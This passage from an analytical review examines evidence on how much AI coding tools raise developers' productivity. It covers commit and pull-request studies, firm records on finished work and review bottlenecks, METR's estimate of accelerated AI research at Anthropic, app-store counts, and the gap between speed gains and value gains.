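| Demirer and colleagues | Public GitHub users, many only occasionally active | Supervised agents, 2025 | Commits +109%, pull requests +65%, releases +20% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Active Microsoft engineers | Command-line agents, 2026 | Merged pull requests +24% |
| Daniotti et al. | American developers writing public Python code | Mostly autocomplete and chatbots, to 2024 | Commits +3.6% at 29% AI use |
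| He and colleagues | Open-source projects | Cursor, 2024–2025 | Early gain gone by the third month |
| Awan | 669 developers in projects with agents | Agents | Coding effort stable, longer descriptions, more testing |

None of these studies found a lasting fall in the amount of code people produce. The large studies of individuals found increases, and even the Cursor projects sped up temporarily. The increases range from almost nothing to more than double, and better tools explain only some of that range. In the GitHub study, which used one method throughout, the gain in commits was 36% with autocomplete and 109% with supervised agents, although the two groups were made up of different people.

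The people using a tool seem to matter at least as much as the tool itself. On GitHub, Claude Code users opened 146% more pull requests. At Microsoft, engineers merged only 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code than in weeks when they didn't. The tool's abilities alone cannot explain why one gain is thirteen times the other. The ranking of the tools also changed, with Copilot CLI well ahead of Claude Code at Microsoft, at a gain of 25%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI was better adapted to the way Microsoft works.

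Microsoft's engineers were already busy and already had AI in their editors, so the closest comparison on GitHub is with people who open many pull requests. When Demirer and colleagues divided developers by that measure, the three most active tenths gained 36%, 26% and 9%, a range that includes Microsoft's 24%. For full-time developers, the two studies' results may therefore be much closer than their headline figures. The larger GitHub averages mostly describe people who code occasionally, who have more room to grow in percentage terms.

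The studies seem to disagree about whether experience helps, but the researchers measured experience differently. Less active developers gained most on GitHub, where activity was measured by recent commits. In the Python study, which used years on GitHub, only experienced developers gained. At Microsoft, which used years at the company, the newest and longest-serving employees gained most. A programmer with twenty years' experience who commits to a public project once a month is inactive by the first measure and senior by the second. These results would all be possible if AI helped most when someone knows enough to judge the code but has had little time to write it. To test that, researchers would need to record skill and free time separately, and GitHub's public records contain neither.

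## Company records of code and finished work

Many companies keep records that cover more than Microsoft's counts of merged pull requests. Their teams list each planned piece of work in a tracking system such as Jira and close the entry when the work is done, so researchers can compare the code people wrote with the work they finished.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied the records of 718 firms with about 700,000 workers. The records came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The data cover about 300 million work events, from commits to calendar meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026, and include each firm's use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

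### More code, little more finished work

Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. As with individual developers, the comparison would be misleading if firms adopted the tools when they were about to grow anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing is close to accidental, because firms first have to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run small pilots, and some take much longer than others.

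Finished work was measured in Jira issues and epics. An issue is a single piece of work, which a team closes once the code is live. An epic is an entire feature or project.

| Measure | Change after assistants | Change after agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not statistically significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not statistically significant | +23% |
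| Issues and epics completed | Small rise, not statistically significant | Small rise, not statistically significant; above 12% unlikely |

The last row doesn't rule out a useful gain in completed work. The study could easily have missed a 10% increase from agents, but even a 12% increase would be only about half the rise in pull requests.

The gains in code are much smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found for individual developers on GitHub. Chen and Stratton think this is because they measured the effect on a whole firm, including engineers who rarely or never used the tools. Including those engineers should shrink the gains in both code and finished work, so it does not explain the gap between the two.

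Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become bigger, since a team that closes ten large issues instead of ten small ones does more work without raising the count. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average did not change. This makes bigger issues an unlikely explanation, though the prediction could miss improvements in quality that leave no trace in an issue's record.

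Firms might also have used the gain to cut staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If a firm cut its engineers by 10% and still finished the same amount of work, each remaining engineer would be finishing 11% more, but the firm's total would not show that gain.

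Another limit is that coding agents spread during 2025 and the records end in March 2026, so many firms had used them for only a few months. A team that began an epic with an agent in January may not have finished it by then.

### How review absorbs extra code

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap after agents arrived to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision and wrote more comments on each one. In their model, AI changes the amount and quality of the code that reaches reviewers, and either change can overload them.

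A made-up example shows why quality matters as much as volume. A team opens 100 pull requests a month, and 20 need a second review after revisions, so its reviewers do 120 reviews. With agents, the team opens 123. If the share needing a second review rises from 20% to 30%, the reviewers face 160 reviews, a third more than before. If they can do only 120, they will finish about 92 pull requests a month, eight fewer than before.

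Reviewers faced with more code can work longer, read less carefully or get help from AI, so finished work need not fall. Longer reviews also don't necessarily mean that review is limiting output. If every change waits an extra day but reviewers still get through all of them, the team finishes as much in a year as it would without the delay. Output falls only if reviewers can't keep up, or if they take time from other work to do so.

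Some of Jellyfish's own engineers used Bugbot, an AI tool that reviews code. Their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete instead of 5.5, but they merged about twice as many. If work flowed steadily, merging twice as many changes, with each taking 3.2 times as long, would mean having roughly 6.5 times as many open at once. Jellyfish thinks the changes were competing for reviewers' attention.

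Code can also pass review without producing much finished work. Dubach reports data from June 2025 on more than 10,000 developers, collected by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and these were 154% larger, but the teams completed only 21% more tasks. Reviews took 91% longer. These figures imply about 64% more pull requests and roughly four times as much code per task. Reviewers had approved that code, so limited review capacity alone cannot explain why teams completed so few extra tasks. Some of the code may have been longer than necessary, and some may have fixed earlier changes.

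Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes a similar ratio in data from GitClear, another analytics company: about four times the code for roughly a tenth more delivered value. GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges that part of even this small gain arises because stronger developers were more likely to use AI. The same problem could affect the Faros comparison. Chen and Stratton followed firms through the change, which reduces this problem and makes their study the best of these for judging how much finished work AI adds.

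### Checking code alone

Someone working alone doesn't wait for a colleague's review or benefit from one. The choir developer can either personally check each change an agent returns or publish it unchecked.

Suppose an agent makes 30 changes to the choir app in a week and three of them contain faults. At 15 minutes per change, checking them all takes seven and a half hours, which may be more than the developer has. If the developer publishes them all unchecked, the singers will find the faults. A play button that sometimes sticks is a small nuisance that the developer can fix when somebody complains. A fault that shows members' email addresses to strangers is much worse, because the strangers may still have the addresses after it is fixed. The developer could therefore check only the changes that involve private data or could delete someone's recordings. If there are six of those, checking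 takes an hour and a half.

AI reviewers offer a way to check more code in less time. Developers already use them widely; according to Osmani, GitHub's has done more than 60 million reviews. At Jellyfish, human reviewers requested 39% fewer changes from Bugbot users, which suggests that the tool catches some problems before a person sees them. But Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* reports that, among its customers, people responded to only 56% of AI reviews, and only 18% led to a code change. The low rates could mean that most of the code was already fine or that many comments were unhelpful. A developer working alone still has to decide which comments matter.

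The company results therefore apply only partly to individuals. A solo developer who skips review can publish code as soon as it is written, so waiting for colleagues' reviews cannot be what slows that person down. Researchers could measure how much review matters by comparing the gap between commits and releases in solo and team projects. If review is the main cause, the gap should be much smaller in solo projects. If the gap is about as large, the cause is more likely something both groups share, such as deciding what to build.

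### Anthropic's faster progress

The strongest evidence that AI can greatly speed up finished work comes from the companies that develop it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Improved models are Anthropic's product, so this rate is a closer measure of output than a count of commits.

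According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

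Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

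Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, the part that matters most for the productivity paradox, so outsiders can't tell which slow steps METR considered.

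Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although its public wording made the estimate sound lower. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate centred on a speedup of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

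### The gap inside Anthropic

A doubling of progress is far more than the 12% limit for ordinary firms. But Anthropic also has a large gap between code and results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites an engineering director at Anthropic who described verification, code review and security as the new constraints.

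Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that the researchers themselves must be working two to three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software methods and more computing power for training. If only software progress has sped up, it must have sped up by more than overall progress. For example, if each had contributed half of the earlier growth, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double.

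Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that their labor, L, and the computing power for experiments, C, matter equally:

software progress = L^0.5 × C^0.5

If C does not grow faster than before, labor has to become four times as productive to double software progress and nine times to triple it. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess was about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. The agreement between the two figures is weak support, because people's estimates of their own speed are unreliable and the assumptions behind Cotra's guess are very uncertain.

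If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in what researchers can do became a twofold gain in progress. The gain shrank in the same way on GitHub, though it was much smaller to begin with. But a twofold gain is hard to reconcile with the elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub data. With that elasticity and equal weights, even infinitely productive labor would speed up software progress by only 26%. AI must either be making up for scarce inputs better than that elasticity allows, or be improving steps besides the researchers' labor, for instance by choosing experiments that use less computing power.

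### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

How much this success rate raises output depends partly on how long the results take to check. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks that would each take three hours, the agent completes 46, and the researcher redoes the other 54 from scratch. If checking each result takes 20 minutes, the whole set takes about 195 hours instead of 300, so the researcher works 1.5 times as fast. If checking takes an hour, the researcher works only 1.15 times as fast, and at 83 minutes there is no gain. This calculation leaves out two possible benefits. The researcher may learn something useful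 from a failed attempt, or may delegate tasks that would otherwise have gone undone.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A project that needs both would still depend on people for much of the complex coding.

OpenAI also tracked lines of code changed, the number of research experiments and its own version of the Epoch index. Lines of code have the same weakness here as elsewhere, and experiments, like commits, are only intermediate steps. Only the index measures the models the research produces. The 46% figure is good evidence that agents can now take over substantial pieces of work, but much weaker evidence about how much more OpenAI finishes.

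### Why the results differ

Newer models probably explain part of the difference. Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, while METR's assessment ran until late October and included models Anthropic had not released. But the faster progress at Anthropic began around October 2025, when the firms in the Jellyfish data already had agents too, so newer models are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

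The AI companies also spend far more on agents than solo developers do. OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million for one person. With that budget, a researcher can have many agents try the same problem and keep the best result. A solo developer can do this only on a small scale, and only where picking the best result is quick.

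Finished work is easiest to judge when a computer can score it, as with the training script in METR's pilot. METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Many issues in a company's Jira records have no such score, so a person has to decide whether the change does what customers need.

Chen and Stratton counted completed pieces of work, while METR measured how fast Anthropic's test score was rising. A few important discoveries could double the growth of that score without Anthropic completing more projects. Similarly, an ordinary firm could close the same number of issues as before and have a much better product. Chen and Stratton also averaged over hundreds of firms, while METR studied one of the companies most likely to benefit from AI. Both findings could be correct even if Anthropic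 and the other firms used the same models.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving ordinary firms the newest models and a large budget, then comparing the gains on work that a computer can score and work that it can't. If both gains were large, older tools and smaller budgets would explain most of the shortfall in the Jellyfish data. If only the scorable work sped up, the choir developer should expect much less than Anthropic's doubling, because automatic tests can't measure whether singers will find the app useful.

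## Counts of new apps and of the people who use them

If AI made developers several times faster, software stores should have filled up with new programs. Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, asked why they had not. Shovelware is software made in bulk with little care. Judge, a developer, expected a flood of it, including "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main store for PC games. Even bad programs would show that developers were working faster.

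### Judge's coin toss and his charts

Judge had been an early fan of AI coding until he read METR's 2025 trial, in which developers using AI felt faster but were slower. A week earlier he had told someone that AI made him about 25% faster, so he decided to test himself. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished.

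After six weeks, Judge's median result was a 21% slowdown with AI. He acknowledged that this was not statistically significant, and that he would need another four months of data just to tell whether AI made him faster or slower. He had better grounds for ruling out a doubling of his speed, which he argued would have been obvious even in a small trial. But the trial covered only one person, using the tools of mid-2025.

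Judge also collected charts of new software releases, which he called "flat at best". He concluded that "Nobody is shipping more than before" and told developers who found the tools clunky to trust their gut. This advice is odd because his essay begins by describing how badly developers judge their own speed.

Searls objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* (2025) that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools became useful. Later data support Searls. Malo, Yu and Qiu compiled monthly counts of new packages, reusable code that other programs can install, in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). Between December 2022 and January 2025, when chatbots and autocomplete were the main tools, growth slowed from 26% a year to 1% on PyPI, a collection of Python packages, and from 39% to 19% on crates.io, the equivalent for the language Rust. After agents arrived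 in February 2025, growth rose to 23% on PyPI and 123% on crates.io.

Judge was therefore probably right that the early tools had not caused a surge in new software, but his data ended too soon to show much about agents. However, spam can inflate the package counts, and PyPI's growth has only returned to about its rate before ChatGPT.

### The surge in new apps

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces by the month each first appeared. They used repeated snapshots of the stores because a list of today's apps would leave out older ones that have disappeared.

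| Marketplace | New programs a month before the rise | New programs a month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000, from 2023 to early 2025 | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025 | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration |

Google Play's mild rise came after its monthly count of new apps had been falling since mid-2020, when it was over 120,000, so even a flat count would have been an improvement. Google also removes far more apps than the other stores do, which makes its numbers harder to interpret.

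The Chrome Web Store offers browser extensions, which are usually simpler than phone apps. Growth there began in 2024, before coding agents arrived, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that autocomplete may have been enough to speed up work on such small programs. There was no rise on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, and they think this is because its developers use AI less.

*The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) reports more recent totals from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Developers released about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. According to TechSpot (2026), the store was on course for more than a million new apps in 2026, above the previous record of 890,000 in 2016.

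Whether that would be a record depends on the source, since Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the 2016 total at over a million. Appfigures also estimated smaller recent rises than Sensor Tower, of 24% in 2025 and, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), 60% in the first quarter of 2026. MacStories advises taking such reports "with a large grain of salt", but both firms found a large increase after years of decline.

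In GitHub's totals, which run later into 2026, Malo and colleagues found that people created 67% more public repositories in the latest twelve months than in the twelve before. In September, their search turned up 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, about twenty times as many as a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from developers crediting the tools more often, since doing so is optional.

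### More apps from each developer, or more developers

The number of new apps on the App Store doubled, while individual developers' releases on GitHub rose by only about 30%. These can both be true if many of the new apps come from people who had never published one before.

Suppose 100 developers used to publish 100 apps a year between them. If each now publishes 30% more, they publish 130. If the store receives 200, the other 70 must come from newcomers. The comparison is loose, because a release on GitHub is often a new version of an old program, but it shows why a doubled total does not mean a typical developer builds twice as much.

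Newcomers appear to be contributing to the surge in new apps. TechSpot attributes it mainly to people with little or no coding experience, who describe the app they want to a service such as Replit or Bolt.new, which then builds a working program. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024, though many accounts are inactive. The GitHub estimates of individual output do not include these beginners.

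The number of new apps per developer would be better evidence about the productivity paradox than the total number of new apps. Apple could check whether people who had published an app before 2025 now publish more often. If the total has doubled but these developers publish at about the same rate, AI has mostly let more people build software, which is a benefit but not the same as making existing developers more productive.

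### The same use spread over more apps

Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used the new apps. For each month's new apps, they totaled use over the first three months after launch. They counted downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. Apple does not show downloads, so they counted ratings there. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

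Total use did not rise in any of the three stores. It was roughly the same in 2024 and 2025 for iPhone and Android apps. For Chrome extensions it fell quickly, but it had been falling before agents arrived.

This is strong evidence that AI has helped developers create neither a few huge hits nor thousands of niche apps with a few hundred users each. Either would have raised the total, since even small audiences add up across thousands of apps.

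New apps could still make people better off without raising total use if users switched to apps that suited them better. To test this, Demirer and colleagues measured how many new apps attracted few users. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The share of Android apps with very few downloads also rose, but by less. Demirer and colleagues therefore rule out this benefit too, because users who switched would have lifted the new apps above these low thresholds.

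That conclusion is too strong, because a smaller share of a larger number can still be more apps. If 50,000 new iPhone apps come out in a month and 21% of them reach ten ratings, 10,500 apps find at least a modest audience. If 80,000 come out and only 14% reach ten ratings, the number is 11,200. At these rates, the number of iPhone apps that reach ten ratings rises whenever the number of new apps grows by more than half. For Chrome extensions, growth of about a fifth is enough.

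An app also usually needs many more than ten users to get ten ratings, because most people never rate an app. If 40 singers use the choir app every week and two of them rate it, it counts as having failed to find an audience, even though it reached everyone it was meant for. It would also miss the Android threshold of 100 downloads, since it would have only 40.

### Poor apps or busy users

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why total use stayed flat, and their data cannot separate them.

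One explanation is that the additional apps are not good enough. AI makes it easier to write an app and put it in a store, but somebody still has to test it, polish it and keep changing it until people want it. People may also build more apps that nobody expected to be popular, because building them takes less work. News reports fit this explanation. TechSpot describes clones of established apps, apps that mishandle private data and apps that don't do what their descriptions promise. But journalists look for bad examples, and the stores had plenty of bad apps before AI.

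Games may show a similar pattern. *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on the forum of the game-making tool Godot, points to a sharp rise in new Steam games in 2024 and 2025. Most of the increase was in games that Valve, which owns Steam, classes as "limited".

The other explanation is that users have only so much time and attention. If downloads of new apps stay at a million a month while the number of new apps doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the average new app gets half as many downloads, even if the added apps are just as good. Users seem to be near a limit. App Store downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Worldwide app downloads in the third quarter were 37.6 billion, just 0.1% more than a year before, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026).

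Competition for attention has also grown among programmers. People present their projects on the forum Hacker News in posts labelled "Show HN". Malo and colleagues counted an average of 3,846 such posts a month over the latest year, up from 823 in early 2022. Show HN posts now make up 12.9% of all stories on the forum, compared with 3.3% before.

But limited attention can't explain the flat totals by itself. New apps compete with old ones as well as with one another, so better new apps could have taken users from older apps without anyone spending more time on their phone. This had not happened by early 2026. Either the new apps were no better than what people already had, or people didn't find them or didn't think they were worth switching to.

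An app store could test this by picking new apps at random and showing them prominently for a few weeks. If the people who installed them kept using them about as much as established apps of the same kind, the main problem would be getting noticed. If most people deleted them within days, the problem would be quality. A developer with a free evening could use the result to decide whether to improve the choir app or write to choirs about it.

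It may also be too early to judge. The data cover barely a year of agent use, and apps often improve over several versions as users complain. A three-month window would miss a choir app that spreads when singers return after the summer. Ratings and downloads are rough measures of value. A download of a free app counts the same whether the person opens it once or uses it every day for years.

### Software that no store counts

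Counts of new apps in stores leave out other things developers make with AI. If the choir developer puts the player on a web page and sends the singers a link, no store records it. If the developer of an established music player adds a slow-practice mode, the count does not change, although the update might help far more singers than the choir app.

People also build tools that only they or their colleagues use. Malo and colleagues cite the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 13,338 respondents described the software they build in-house. About 77% made small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team, while only 18.6% said they were replacing a product they would otherwise pay for. The survey measures how common private tools are, but not how much AI has increased their number.

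A survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026 asked more directly about the effect of agents. Malo and colleagues report that 32% of the 1,719 respondents, weighted by the size of their countries' economies, said their organization had passed up at least one software purchase because staff could make their own version with coding agents. One such decision is enough for a "yes", so a company that skipped a $10 subscription counts as much as one that cancelled a large contract. A "yes" also doesn't mean that anyone finished the replacement.

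National statistics show no such shift. Malo and colleagues report that firms' spending on building their own software fell slightly as a share of American software investment, from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while ready-made software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But government statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay the developers, so measured investment would stay the same if the same staff built twice as many tools for the same salaries.

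Some small programs may be unnecessary because people can ask a chatbot to reword a paragraph or convert a list instead of installing or building an app. According to 吳, revenue from generative AI apps rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while total downloads hardly changed. This is what one would expect if chatbots were replacing small apps, but it doesn't prove that they are.

### When building is cheaper than buying

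Malo and colleagues set out the costs that decide whether someone should build a tool or buy one. If monthly costs stay constant over T months, their comparison is

cost of buying = pT + I + A + S

cost of building = B + V + M + (h + m)T + λF

For buying, p is the monthly price, I is the cost of connecting the product to other systems, A is the cost of administration, and S is the cost of being locked in to one seller. For building, B is the cost of writing the tool, V is the cost of checking it, and M is the cost of moving to it. Hosting, h, and maintenance, m, are monthly costs. The last term, λF, is the expected cost of failures. AI clearly lowers the cost of writing the tool, but whether it also lowers the cost of checking, maintenance and failures is an open question.

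Suppose a developer whose time is worth $50 an hour pays $15 a month for a screen recorder, or $360 over two years. Writing a replacement by hand would take 40 hours, checking it one hour, and maintaining it 15 minutes a month, for a two-year total of $2,350. If an agent cuts the writing to four hours, the total falls to $550, less than a quarter of the old cost, but buying is still cheaper. Even if the agent wrote the tool instantly, building would cost $350 and save only $10. For a team of ten who each pay $15 a month, buying costs $3,600 over the same period, and building is much cheaper as long as the extra users don't add much maintenance. This may be one reason to expect organizations to build replacements before individuals do.

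Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products in advance, including Photoshop, Notion and the screen recorder Loom, and searched for free alternatives whose code is public. They found 575 possible alternatives, a third of them started after February 2025. They call 575 an upper limit because they matched projects to products partly by keyword. When they searched more strictly, for active and reasonably popular projects that name the product they replace, they found 45.

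Few of the alternatives they tracked have attracted many users. In records from Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, the Notion alternative AppFlowy had 2.4% as many installations as Notion. The exception was Bruno, an alternative to the developer tool Postman, with 54% as many installations as Postman. Bruno's creators started it before ChatGPT existed, and Postman's installations also kept rising.

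The Craft suite shows that a project can produce a large amount of code quickly without its software being ready for real work. Its developers started all 12 applications, which are meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD, within about a week in autumn 2026. In 12 days of public work, the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of its commits listed an AI as co-author. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or asked for features. The project's own roadmaps describe nine of the applications as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and rate the median application as 50% ready for real work.

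## Surveys and work records on which projects people choose

An app store counts a weekend experiment and a tool that a whole choir depends on as one app each. The value AI adds to a developer's work depends on which they build, and AI affects that choice because people take on tasks that now take less effort. A developer can therefore work three times as fast without producing three times as much value.

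### Speed gain and value gain

The speed gain is the time a person's tasks would take without AI divided by the time they take with it. The value gain is the value of the person's work with AI divided by the value of what they would do without it in the same hours. If AI made every task three times as fast, and doing three times as much of the same work tripled its value, both gains would be threefold. They differ when AI speeds up some tasks more than others and people change what they do.

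*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides eight hours between documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't change the time for a document. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. With that formula, the engineer does best by spending half the day on each, with or without AI. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

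The speed gain depends on which day's tasks are used to measure it. The old tasks took eight hours without AI and would take 4.8 with it, a speedup of 1.67 times. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 24 without it, a speedup of 3 times. The value rises from 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) proved that the value gain lies between the speed gain on old tasks and the speed gain on new tasks if the person divides their time to get the most value and judges correctly how much AI speeds up each task, and if doubling every task doubles the value. The speed gain on old tasks then understates the value gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that take much less time with AI. The speed gain on new tasks overstates it because it counts hours that the person would never have spent on those tasks without AI. Real developers'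 value gains can fall outside this range. Someone who overestimates how much AI speeds up a task, as developers in METR's 2025 trial did, may switch to work that is worth less than what they gave up.

The choir developer could have a threefold speed gain and a much smaller value gain. Suppose they have 20 hours a month and used to spend them on ten ordinary tasks, such as fixing the speed control, at two hours each. With an agent, each task takes an hour and a half. They spend the five hours saved on ten extras, such as a chart of how often the tenors practise. Each extra takes half an hour with the agent, compared with four hours by hand. They would never have made any of the extras by hand, so half of the AI-assisted tasks are new. Suppose also that an ordinary task is worth 10 points and an extra 4.

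| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary tasks | 20 | 15 | 100 |
| Ten extras | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 140 |

The month's work took 20 hours and would have taken 60 by hand, so the speed gain is 3 times. The same 20 hours used to produce 100 points of value and now produce 140, so the value gain is 1.4 times. The number of tasks has doubled, but the number of ordinary tasks has not changed. The developer would be right about the threefold speedup, and might still wonder why the app had improved so little.

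The extras are a sensible choice because they bring 8 points an hour with AI, while another ordinary task would bring 6.7. If each extra were worth 10 points, the value gain would be twofold. The gain could be at most threefold, because an extra worth more than 20 points would already have been worth making by hand.

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than you would expect from the time saved. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. The work took minutes when it would once have taken months, but they consider the gain in value modest because the person had built almost no such apps before.

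That inference is weaker than it sounds, because a project that becomes worthwhile only when building takes less time could be worth anything up to the time it would once have taken. The limit is lower for these apps. The same person had also decided that building apps with earlier AI tools was not worth the effort, so the apps are probably worth less than the time they would have taken with those tools.

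### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains in speed and value. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers. The median reported speed gain was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Respondents answered three questions about the value of their work last month. They estimated how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should have agreed, since someone who needs two months without AI produces half as much in one. They differed noticeably, so the wording alone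 affects the result.

If these answers are roughly right, they could explain part of the productivity paradox even if no slow step holds the work back. People who work three times as fast and expect three times the value would be disappointed by a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected speed gains to be larger than value gains because people take on quick, less valuable tasks. For example, someone who spends a tenth of their week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI has a speed gain of 3.9 times, even if AI does nothing for the rest of their work. METR was surprised that the difference was not larger. The survey did not record which tasks people had added, so this explanation for the difference is unconfirmed.

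All the figures are self-reported. METR recruited participants mainly through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average. Participants had programmed for 12 years on average but had used AI agents for only seven months.

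METR has some reason to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know how badly developers judged their speed in its 2025 trial, reported the lowest value gains of any group, though they may have been either more accurate or too cautious as a result. METR also examined seven people who had reported a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

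Participants also estimated their value gain at other dates, using the same wording. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. People may misremember their gain from a year earlier, but the trend suggests that they see some value in the extra work.

### Estimates from records of work

Coding agents record what people ask them to do, so researchers can estimate time savings without relying only on people's memory. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR estimated the time the staff spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

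By this measure, the staff did their Claude Code tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they could have by hand. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

METR gives three reasons why these figures overstate productivity:

- **Task substitution.** People use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip, such as building tools that are nice to have.
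- **Selection.** The sessions leave out work done without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings gets through 2.5 times as much in the day.
- **Specialisation.** Staff usually do the kind of work they are good at, so without AI they would have been faster than the typical engineer the language model had in mind.

One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the hours that all eight would have taken by hand. If this person worked four times as fast with AI and the extra work was worth nothing, they would produce 2.1 times as much value. Eight pull requests from one person are too few to give a general rate. In the *Claude at Work Survey* of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would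 not have happened otherwise. That figure is approximate because the question offered only ranges such as "0-20%" and "20-40%".

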